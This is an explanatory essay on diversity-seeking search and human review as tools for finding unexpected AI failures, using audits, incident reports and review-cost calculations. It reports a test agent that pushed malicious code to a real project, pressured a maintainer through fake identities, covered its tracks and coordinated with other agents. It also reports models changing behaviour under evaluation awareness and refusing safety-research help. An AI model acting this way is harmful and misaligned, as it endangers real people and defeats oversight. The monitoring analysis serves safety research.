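AlphaPetri, a project from outside Anthropic, searches for seeds by evolution. It generates candidates, uses Petri to audit a target with them, and alters and recombines the ones that draw the worst behavior. A seed gets a bonus for eliciting rare behavior, where rarity is one minus the share of seeds that elicit that behavior. For example, if 3 seeds in 60 lead to self-preservation, the rarity of self-preservation is 0.95. AlphaPetri takes its list of behaviors from Petri's existing scoring categories, so behavior that fits none of them gets no rarity bonus.

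In a small pilot, AlphaPetri's developers evolved 15 seeds meant to elicit deception and tested them on the model Kimi K2. Four of them drew a deception score of at least 7 out of 10, as did 5 of 15 human-written seeds. The developers call this parity, but with so few seeds, either method could be considerably better. The comparison should also have favored AlphaPetri, because its seeds all aimed at deception, while the human seeds came from Petri's general collection, which covers many behaviors.

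One published seed asks the model to certify that a lending system is fair while presenting evidence of discrimination as statistically insignificant. Kimi K2 complied, and the judge scored this as "unprompted" deception, although the prompt had more or less asked for it. The judge was also one of the two models that had generated the seeds.

The developers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 43 evolved seeds and saw one case of deception and several other kinds of misbehavior. The judge labeled one of these as facilitating terrorism, though it was about financial cybercrime.

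AlphaPetri's developers hope it will cover a wider range of scenarios than people do, save expert time, and find kinds of scenarios no person would think of. The pilot doesn't test any of this. It suggests that a program can write seeds that work, which is useful, but the case for evolving seeds depends on whether they reveal behavior that human-written ones miss.

### Audits before release

Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also uses Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

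In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A reviewer would want to know this before release. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, and some may be reasonable, but a lab that relies on the model for safety work would need to decide which refusals to accept.

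Later audits are harder to interpret because newer models more often treat the audit as a test and let that influence what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it. An investigator reviewed each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. 43 percent of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

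The share of transcripts in which the model noticed a test may be even higher, because a transcript scores 5 or less if the model notices the test but doesn't act on it. cheema mainly complains that the card has little information about how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If it made the model more careful, the audit overstates the model's safety. But a model might also misbehave more in a test because it assumes nothing is real.

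Audits can also miss behaviors because they are short. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology discusses a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that a short review can't easily test the long, networked tasks it was worried about. This is a reason to keep monitoring a model after the audit ends.

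Reading transcripts afterwards can also miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

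Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed because no team could read that many. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly strong evidence about that kind of incident, but the search would miss strange behavior that left no sign of internet access. Claude may also overlook kinds of misconduct that it doesn't recognize as a problem.

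### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, a test by UK AISI triggered the kind of behavior that safety tests are supposed to catch before it reaches anyone. The test was a routine measurement of hacking ability, not a search for diverse behavior. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

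UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, describes the most serious case, in which one of the agents, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, researched its maintainers, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

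A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It attributes this to good security practice, human judgment and caution about AI-generated code, but in several cases the only safeguard was an alert person.

The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These numbers don't give a reliable rate, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

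The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, so an agent had been able to pursue real people for up to three days.

Afterwards, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. They also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

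The investigators found several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. But agents also exceeded them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute hadn't told agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and they didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

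It was unclear at first whether the agent believed the people it targeted were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model again in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave didn't support this. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, but the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

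Anthropic also studied the transcripts and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer models did better in the follow-up tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this is due to better training or to the models recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models only got better at spotting tests, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

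UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, it made the three changes listed in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI:

- It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test.
- It introduced monitoring that watches a test while it runs.
- It reviewed the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

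The pause lasted about two months. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't be safe, fast and novel all at once. That may be too strong as a general rule, but in this case making the tests safer clearly took time.

A search for variety probably needs tighter limits than a single test does. It keeps unusual behavior and tries variations on it, so if creating a fake account counted as novel, later rounds would probably produce more fake accounts. A search may also run thousands of times with nobody watching. Automated Capability Discovery runs the code its scientist writes in containers that block unauthorized network access. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor makes up the results of the target's tools, so the target can't send a real email. Petri Dish uses real coding software but runs it in a sandbox.

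The four earlier break-ins show why someone also has to check that the isolation works. Telling a model it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Good containment makes the results harder to judge. In a sealed test, a model that decides its victims aren't real is correct, so a reviewer may be inclined to excuse what it does to them. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also concluded that a real maintainer wasn't real.

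## What the cases show about coverage

The projects so far searched very different things, but in all of them a person or a model had to determine what counted as a different behavior.

| Case | What the search varied | Who defined "different" | Unexpected behavior | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Gaits | Researchers, by foot contact | Walking on its elbows | Researchers, from a video |
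| Marple | Statements about a software design | Researchers, by region of the design's state space | Unwanted behavior in door locks and robot navigation | Developers |
| Curious game agents | Places on a map | Researchers, by position | A gap that threw players out of the map | Researchers |
| RAID (ice hockey) | Ways to score | Researchers and developers, by position and type of shot | Goals without a shot | Researchers |
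| ReQueST | Imagined trajectories | Researchers, by distance between states | None that stood out | Simulated users |
| Bottle scenarios | Bottle positions and a person's path | Researchers, by spacing and straightness | An arm stuck at the nearer of two bottles in line | Researchers |
| MADRID (football) | Starting positions | Researchers, by the ball's location | Own goals under no pressure | Researchers |
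| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts | Researchers, by kind of harm and attack style | New examples of known harms | Judge models; people checked 100 replies |
| QDHF | Arm movements, maze policies, images | Programs standing in for people | None that stood out | Programs; people compared images |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Tasks for a language model | A language model | Mistakes in short sums | A judge model; people checked its scoring |

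People often noticed something that the axes didn't measure, such as the bottles standing in line, but only because the search had happened to keep an example of it.

### Two robots and a vase

Suppose a search describes household robots by where they stop and scores them by speed. One robot goes around a table and takes 12 seconds. Another cuts the corner, knocks over a vase and takes 9. Both stop at the same spot, so they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the faster one, which broke the vase. A reviewer watching the clip will see the damage but won't learn that the search also found a harmless route. If the collision had slowed the second robot to 15 seconds, the archive would have kept the first, and the reviewer would have had no reason to consider whether a robot might break a vase.

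A search distinguishes solutions only by the differences its descriptor records, and it must ignore some differences to be practical. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, point out that many points in a search space collapse into a single behavior, which makes searching for novelty feasible. The walking robot has more than 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, too many for any search to keep apart, and its grid sorts them into 15,625 cells, with an average of over 10⁴² gaits per cell.

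The drawback is that the results depend on what somebody believed beforehand. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) makes this objection to novelty search in general. Fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs, has a similar weakness. *Novelty Not Found* explains that fuzzers usually keep only inputs that make the program take a new step through its code, on the assumption that new steps are interesting. Such a fuzzer would discard an input that follows a familiar path through a shop's software but produces a negative price.

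One reply is to record more. Raisbeck and colleagues mention projects that use the states a system passes through, or the memory of the computer running the simulation. A broken vase would probably change that memory, but so would every small shift in the robot's position. They also discuss comparing two policies, a and b, by the actions they choose in a fixed set of situations:

d(a, b) = w₁ · dist(a(s₁), b(s₁)) + w₂ · dist(a(s₂), b(s₂)) + …

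Here a(s₁) is the action that policy a chooses in situation s₁, and w₁ is that situation's weight. This comparison would distinguish the two household robots if one of the situations had a vase in the way. But someone has to include that situation, and the comparison can also count two policies as different because of a situation that neither would ever reach.

Another option is to let a pretrained model describe the behavior. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) searches for strategies on both sides of a contest, improving each side in turn against the other. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, converts five frames from a video of each trial into an embedding, a list of 2,560 numbers. Trials that look similar should get similar embeddings.

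The 2,560 axes are too many to divide into a grid, since even two intervals per axis would give 2²⁵⁶⁰ cells. The archive instead has a fixed number of places, whose positions shift as the search finds new behavior. If a new behavior is farther from the nearest place than the two closest places are from each other, it gets its own place and one of those two is removed. Otherwise, it enters the archive only if it outscores the solution in the nearest place.

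Suppose an archive has three places, at 0, 1 and 5 on a line. A new behavior at 9 is 4 away from the nearest place, while the places at 0 and 1 are only 1 apart. The program adds a place at 9 and drops the one at 1, which is closer than 0 to the other places. If the new behavior had been at 5.5, it would have competed for the place at 5.

In a wrestling game between simulated soft robots, this archive covered a median of 39 percent of a test grid. A version with fixed cells covered 31 percent and filled, on average, fewer than 5 of the 20 cells in each archive. In a battle game, searching with CLIP gave wider coverage than searching by the units' positions or by their remaining health and the length of the battle. These results are encouraging, but they come from three runs per method. The researchers also measured coverage by visual difference, which favors a search that selects for it,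 and did not ask people whether the strategies looked different to them.

Whether CLIP would detect the vase depends on the picture. In the wrestling game, the strongest pattern in CLIP's numbers seems to have reflected the robots' speed, and it accounted for only about an eighth of the variation between clips. A vase in the corner of a frame may barely change the numbers, and five frames can miss a brief near-collision. A team can run several descriptors side by side or learn one from people's comparisons, but at least one descriptor still has to detect the vase.

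Keeping several solutions per cell would help even if nobody had thought of vases. With two places per cell, the search would keep both household robots. In a longer search, though, the second-best solution will often be a near-copy of the best, so it may be better to fill the extra place at random from candidates the search would otherwise discard.

Splitting a fixed-size archive into more parts also reduces its breadth. In a card game, Anne and colleagues split 1,000 places among 50 opponents, which left room for 20 decks per opponent and led the search to store similar decks many times. Together, these decks covered 27 to 38 percent of a grid, compared with 62 to 72 percent for a search that used all 1,000 places against one opponent.

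### New but unimportant

Every frame of television static differs from all the earlier ones by about the same large amount, so a search that rewards differences between images could fill an archive with static. The Pokémon agent that stayed in the first town to watch the flowers and water had a milder version of this problem.

Adding a quality score helps novelty search solve mazes. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) tested several methods 50 times on each of 60 mazes. Novelty search reached the exit in 149 of its 3,000 runs, and in 400 when it also rewarded robots for stopping closer to the exit than others that stopped near them. The comparison somewhat favors the version with the quality score, because the researchers used only mazes that it had already solved at least once.

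A quality score reflects what somebody already wants. Closeness to the exit is a good measure in a maze, but it doesn't take vases into account. When Anne and colleagues removed the quality score from the search in their battle game, the best strategies were weaker, but coverage was slightly wider and the QD-score fell only a little. A reviewer who mainly wants breadth may therefore lose little by giving quality a small weight.

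Gravina and colleagues also tried rewarding surprise, which they distinguish from novelty. Their program uses where robots stopped in the last two generations to predict where the next ones will stop, and rewards those that stop elsewhere. They compare this to the "terror birds", man-sized flightless predators that appeared after birds had been getting smaller. The birds broke the trend, but they weren't novel, because large two-legged predators had existed before. Adding surprise to novelty and local competition raised the number of successful runs from 400 to 451. However, the program measures surprise against the search's own recent history, while a reviewer cares about departures from what people expect.

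Realism constraints can keep out static, but ReQueST's parked cars were realistic and still dull. Reddy and colleagues call novelty a naïve stand-in for how useful a label would be. They suggest combining it with predicted reward to find new clips that the agent would also be likely to act out, but they didn't test this. The approach seems promising for a reviewer because such clips show what the agent might do if deployed. A model that predicts which clips are interesting could be used to filter out both parked cars and static, but this could also remove clips a person would have wanted to see.

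### Compared with optimization and random sampling

Ordinary optimization also produces surprising behavior. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020), researchers trained a simulated six-legged robot with a standard reinforcement learning method, and it quite often flipped onto its back and walked upside down. So something like the elbow-walking gait can appear without a search for variety. In this case, it appeared because training got stuck on a mediocre solution.

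Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that optimized only for score in the arcade game Q*bert. It found a way to finish the first level without moving on to the next, and then kept collecting points. This raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

It is therefore more useful to compare what these methods find for the same effort. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, come closest to measuring this. They extended INDAGO, an optimizer that looks for starting conditions in which a trained agent is likely to fail. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, also rewards conditions for differing from those already chosen. They ran both 50 times on a parking agent, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid, and used software to group the failures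 by how the agent had moved.

The next table sets their results beside those of the other projects.

| Case | Search for diversity | Alternative | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 83% | Random sampling, 55% | Filled cells |
| Bottle scenarios | 63% | Optimizer, 39%; random, 48% | Filled cells |
| Wrestling robots | 39% | Random, 26% | Filled cells |
| Game map | 90% | Random agents, easy areas only | Places reached |
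| Parking agent | 7 | Optimizer, 5 | Groups of failures |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | Optimizer, 3 | Groups of failures |
| Walking humanoid | 1 | Optimizer, 1 | Groups of failures |
| Ice hockey | 10 | Ordinary training, 2 | Scoring strategies |
| Robot arms following instructions | Ahead on one model in three | Optimizer | Scenes that cause some failures |
| Evolved audit seeds | 4 of 15 | Human-written, 5 of 15 | High deception scores from a judge model |

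None of these comparisons counted, for both methods, the distinct failures that people had confirmed. The rows about filled cells contain only archive scores, and a method designed to fill cells fills more of them, as expected. The judge model's scores are also automatic.

The parking result is more informative because the optimizer found more failures in total, a median of 14.5 compared with 10 for the diverse search. A person reviewing all of them would have watched about three failures per group from the optimizer and fewer than 1.5 from the diverse search. But the software grouped parking failures by the agent's position over time, so scraping a parked car and crashing into it at the same spot could count as one kind of failure. The gain also depended on how the program chose tests. When Bartlett and colleagues had it choose the test most likely to fail, instead of balancing that likelihood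 against how different the test was, the diverse search found only four groups, fewer than the plain optimizer.

The hockey experiment comes closest to human confirmation, because six of the strategies matched exploits that testers had already found. On the game map, researchers confirmed the faults but didn't report how many the random agents would have revealed. The MADRID team described 11 kinds of football error but didn't do the same for a baseline. In the QDHF study, people compared the results with ordinary sampling, but they judged how varied a set of images looked, not whether anything had gone wrong.

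The case for diversity is strongest when the score misleads the search. In *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*, Feldmeier and Fraser (2024) make this point about programs that test games by playing them. Aiming directly at a particular line of code works well when the score gives enough guidance, but a deceptive score can prevent the search from reaching that line. Results from tasks with deceptive scores may not carry over to other tasks. Gravina and colleagues, for instance, kept only mazes in which a search that rewarded closeness to the exit had failed in all 50 attempts.

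There is good evidence that diversity-seeking search covers more of a chosen grid, and some evidence that it finds more kinds of failure as software counts them. To find out whether people would agree with the software's count, researchers could give two methods the same budget, mix the failures together, and ask people who don't know which method found each one to count the distinct problems.

### Possible is not the same as likely

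A filled cell shows that a behavior can happen, at least in the simulator, but not how often it will. T-MAP found successful attacks for 58 percent of its grid on average. This doesn't mean that 58 percent of real requests would make the agent do harm, because most users never send prompts like these.

The number of times a search finds a behavior isn't a rate either. Lehman and colleagues describe small two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive toward a light. Many spun toward it instead of steering smoothly as in the textbook design. Spinning was common because a very large share of possible controllers produce it, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance. How often spinning appeared therefore partly reflects how the researchers encoded the controllers.

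To estimate a failure rate for a fixed policy, testers have to draw situations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. If k of n such tests fail, the estimate is k/n. If none fail, the true rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, drops below 5 percent only when p exceeds roughly 3/n. A thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, and ruling out one failure in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

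An archive can make this sampling more efficient by showing which situations need more tests. If testers know the share of real use that falls in each cell (w), they can test random situations within each cell to estimate its failure rate (p), then add up the results:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a household robot's trips fall into three cells.

| Situation | Share of trips | Random tests that fail | Contribution to the rate |
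|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Around furniture | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| Past a vase | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% |

If the search looked for failures, it could easily find one in every cell, and the archive would look alarming even though the robot would fail on about 0.24 percent of its trips. The table also shows that the robot breaks about half the vases it passes, which its owner might care about more than the overall rate.

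The testers can't use the archive's elites to estimate p, because each elite is the worst case the search found in its cell. They need new random situations for that. They should also rerun even a single elite a few times if its outcome depends partly on chance. When Anne and colleagues replayed one set of battles with a different random seed, individual scores shifted, although the ranking of the strategies barely changed.

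For an archive of policies, estimating how often training would produce a given behavior requires a sample of separate training runs. None of the 20 separately trained hockey agents learned any of the eight extra strategies that RAID found, so any particular one of the eight probably appears in fewer than 14 percent of ordinary training runs. A developer who plans to train one agent might accept that risk for a harmless trick shot but not for a dangerous behavior.

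An empty cell is weaker evidence than a clean random sample. Even a filled cell can mislead. In the bottle scenarios, a stronger search later found failures in conditions where the arm had looked efficient. Running the search twice from different random starts gives a rough estimate of how many behaviors are missing. If each run finds 20 behaviors and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The two runs together found 30, so about 10 are probably still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because behaviors that are easy for one run to find are usually easy for the other too. The estimate also leaves out any difference the descriptor doesn't record, such as whether a vase is broken or intact.

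## What review costs in human attention

A search can collect more behaviors than anyone has time to review. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reading them all would take about 83 hours. A reviewer with ten hours would get through 120.

If ten of the 1,000 transcripts show a harmful behavior, a random sample of 120 has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them. Each harmful transcript has an 88 percent chance of going unread, so the chance that all ten do is about 0.88¹⁰, or 28 percent. If only one transcript is harmful, the reviewer has a 12 percent chance of reading it.

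The reviewer also has to notice the harm. If they spot it in only 60 percent of the harmful transcripts they read, the two chances drop to about 53 and 7 percent.

### How well people read long transcripts

Five minutes per transcript is probably optimistic. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 paid annotators rated 300 transcripts of AI agents interacting, and each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked people with software expertise to mark every error in an agent's record of its work. A record took 30 to 40 minutes, or about two hours including verification. At 30 minutes per transcript, ten hours cover 20 transcripts, and the 72 percent chance falls to 18 percent.

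People also get tired. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers, mostly on systems in which a person scores or picks the candidates that will breed. Users could usually manage no more than 10 or 20 generations, and each generation had to be small enough to fit on a screen or in the user's memory. One program for breeding images shows 20 at a time, so a user would see 400 images in 20 generations, whereas the walking robot's search tried 40 million gaits. People reviewing a finished archive can take breaks, but the work can still be monotonous, as ReQueST's contractors found.

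Takagi adds that people's preferences drift during a session, and cites simulations in which the search still performed well. A search can recover from one inconsistent choice because many others guide it. But a tired reviewer who passes the only harmful transcript may not get another chance to catch it.

Two people often disagree about the same transcript. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of annotators gave the same answer to 68 percent of yes-or-no questions about what the agents did. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27, which implies that chance alone would produce about 56 percent agreement. Each annotator agreed with an automatic scorer more often than with the other annotator. But people can agree almost completely when the question is narrow. For *Hippo* (2026), two people checked 200 successful runs by web-browsing agents for successes due to luck and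 agreed on 195.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review was thorough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and looked at the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely.

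A better display may improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent's steps, in which they missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. The extra speed still lets a reviewer cover more of the archive in ten hours.

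### Reading one example from each group

A reviewer can save time by grouping similar transcripts and reading one from each group. If the 1,000 transcripts fall into 100 groups of ten, the reading takes a little over eight hours. The reviewer is certain to see the harmful behavior if all ten harmful transcripts are in one group. But if a single harmful transcript is grouped with nine ordinary ones, a random pick from that group has only a 10 percent chance of finding it, and picking the most typical member would probably miss it.

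Grouping therefore works best when bad cases cluster together. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how well such cases cluster for classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. The bad cases were those in which a classifier was confident but wrong. In one test, a model trained on black dogs and on cats of other colors confidently labeled white dogs as cats.

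Their program groups items that have similar features and on which the model is similarly confident. It also gives each group a short description. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely the errors were spread:

entropy = −(s₁ · log₂ s₁ + s₂ · log₂ s₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the first group's share of all the errors. Eight errors in eight different groups have an entropy of 3, while eight errors split evenly between two groups have an entropy of 1. On four datasets, the program's groups had 32 to 37 percent lower entropy than random groups of the same sizes, though some errors were still scattered. Grouping can fail completely if the measure of similarity is poor, as when one of Shelar and Desell's methods put 96 percent of the grouped prompts in a single group.

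### Asking about the uncertain cases

Another approach, like ReQueST's uncertainty queries, is to ask people about the cases a model is least sure of. If a judge model gives a transcript a probability p of being harmful, the expected information from a human verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A transcript with p = 50 percent is worth 1 bit, and one with p = 1 percent is worth only 0.08 bits. The program would therefore send the first to a person.

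Uncertain cases contain many errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied a classifier that detected adult content on web pages. The usual check sampled pages evenly across the range of the classifier's confidence scores, which gave extra weight to uncertain pages. People found errors on 16 percent of the sampled pages, far above the classifier's normal error rate.

The weakness is that the formula relies on the model's own estimate. Attenberg and colleagues complain that methods like this "look exactly where we don't want to look". For example, if the judge gives a harmful transcript a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the program ranks it near the bottom, even though a person's verdict would be surprising enough to provide 6.6 bits of information.

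### Finding confident errors with few labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method for the errors that uncertainty misses. After grouping the items on which the classifier is confident, the program chooses what to show a person:

1. Ask about one random item from each group.
2. Give each group a score, which is its average yield of errors so far plus a bonus for having been sampled little.
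3. Ask about a random item from the group with the highest score, update the scores and repeat until the budget runs out.

The damaged walking robot chose its next gait in a similar way. Here, though, each answer uses up an item, so a group that was full of errors can run out of them. The program therefore gives less weight to a group's older answers once it has sampled that group again.

The budget covered 20 percent of the items. On the cat and dog images, the method came closer to the best possible strategy than random sampling did. It also beat asking about the least confident predictions and asking about the images least like the training data. It asked many questions about white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few about white cats, which the model usually got right.

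The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. The researchers acknowledge that it would otherwise do no better than blind search. The tests favored the method, because in three of the four datasets the researchers had caused the errors by leaving whole subgroups out of the training data. A one-off failure in an archive might not belong to any cluster.

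The program can also keep finding the same problem. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that even the best strategy of this kind returned near-duplicates. On the pet images, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near a cage. Every error earned the same reward, so finding a different kind earned nothing extra.

They propose scoring the whole set of errors found so far by how well it covers the data:

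value = c₁ · m₁ + c₂ · m₂ + …

Here c₁ is the classifier's confidence about item 1, and m₁ is that item's similarity to the nearest known error. Suppose a tabby's similarity to the nearest known error is already 0.90. Finding another tabby error might raise it to 0.95, which adds almost nothing. Finding the first error in an unexplored part of the data might raise many items' similarity from zero to 0.90. In their tests, a method that aimed for this kind of coverage found visibly more varied errors.

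This applies the idea behind diversity-seeking search to the reviewer's questions, and it too depends on someone's choice of similarity measure.

### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find and submit web pages that would fool a classifier. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, depending on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. Trusted raters checked the submissions.

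The team needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether a page had worked, so the team added instant feedback from the classifier. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team split the work into separate tasks for missed hate speech and false alarms, which let it reject many useless submissions automatically.

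In the final version, 27 percent of the pages submitted to the hate speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9 percent in the usual check. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless.

These rates are per page, though, and finding a page that fools a classifier may take much longer than checking one. A fair comparison would count errors found per hour of everyone's time, including the trusted raters'.

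Later projects have combined people and programs. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a system that shows workers a simple rule approximating how a model makes its confident predictions and challenges them to find exceptions. A public contest described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* rewarded people for finding images that the best classifiers of the time got wrong.

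All these methods need a settled idea of what counts as an error. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute the right answer once they saw the page. That assumption works for finding new kinds of hate speech, such as their examples of hatred of dwarves and of data miners. It works less well for unjudged behavior, because somebody has to decide that a behavior is an error before the organizer can pay for finding it.

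### Letting a model read first

AI companies already rely on models to choose what human reviewers read. Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent transcripts a week, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates is less than 0.01 percent of the agents' activity. A judge model can read everything and flag only what looks suspicious.

Two numbers determine how much time such a filter saves. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. If a share π of all transcripts is harmful, then

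share of flagged transcripts that are harmful = π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate)

When harm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate fills the review queue with harmless transcripts. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching filters like the tool's have a sensitivity of about 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent.

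The table applies these figures to the archive of 1,000 transcripts, ten of them harmful. It compares this rough filter with a hypothetical sharp one with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. The last row covers one more transcript, which shows a new kind of harm that the judge can't distinguish from harmless behavior.

| | Rough filter | Sharp filter |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful transcripts flagged | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
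| False alarms | 297 | 20 |
| Time to read everything flagged | 25.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Chance that the new kind of harm gets read | 12% | 2% |

Even the rough filter is useful for familiar harms. A reviewer who reads 120 of the 306 flagged transcripts will see three or four harmful ones on average, compared with about one if the 120 were chosen at random. With the sharp filter, the reviewer can see nine harmful transcripts in under two and a half hours.

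But the rough filter gives no advantage with the new kind of harm. It flags that transcript 30 percent of the time, and the reviewer has time for about 40 percent of what it flags, so the chance that the reviewer reads it is 12 percent, the same as with random reading. The sharp filter lowers that chance to 2 percent. It is better by every ordinary measure, but it hides the behavior that a diversity-seeking search was supposed to reveal.

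Testing the judge won't expose this problem, because researchers measure its sensitivity against human verdicts, and unjudged behavior has none. A judge that agrees with raters on familiar cases about as often as they agree with each other, as the one in Rainbow Teaming did, may still be unreliable on behavior that neither it nor the raters have seen. A capable language model will probably recognize some new harms from its general knowledge, so the 2 percent may be too pessimistic. But no one can know how often it does until people have judged such cases.

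Good results on one kind of transcript may not carry over to another. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitoring models that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

### Checking what the filter rejects

With the sharp filter, the reviewer has time for 91 more transcripts. If they choose these at random from the 971 that the judge rejected, the chance of reading a transcript with the new kind of harm rises from 2 to about 11 percent. This is almost as high as if they chose every transcript they read at random, and they still see all nine familiar cases that the judge flagged.

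Random checks also show how much the judge misses. If one of the 91 checked transcripts is harmful, it represents about 11 harmful transcripts among the 971. The judge would then have caught about 45% of the harmful transcripts, when it was supposed to catch 90%. If the reviewer finds none, the 971 could still include about 30 harmful ones.

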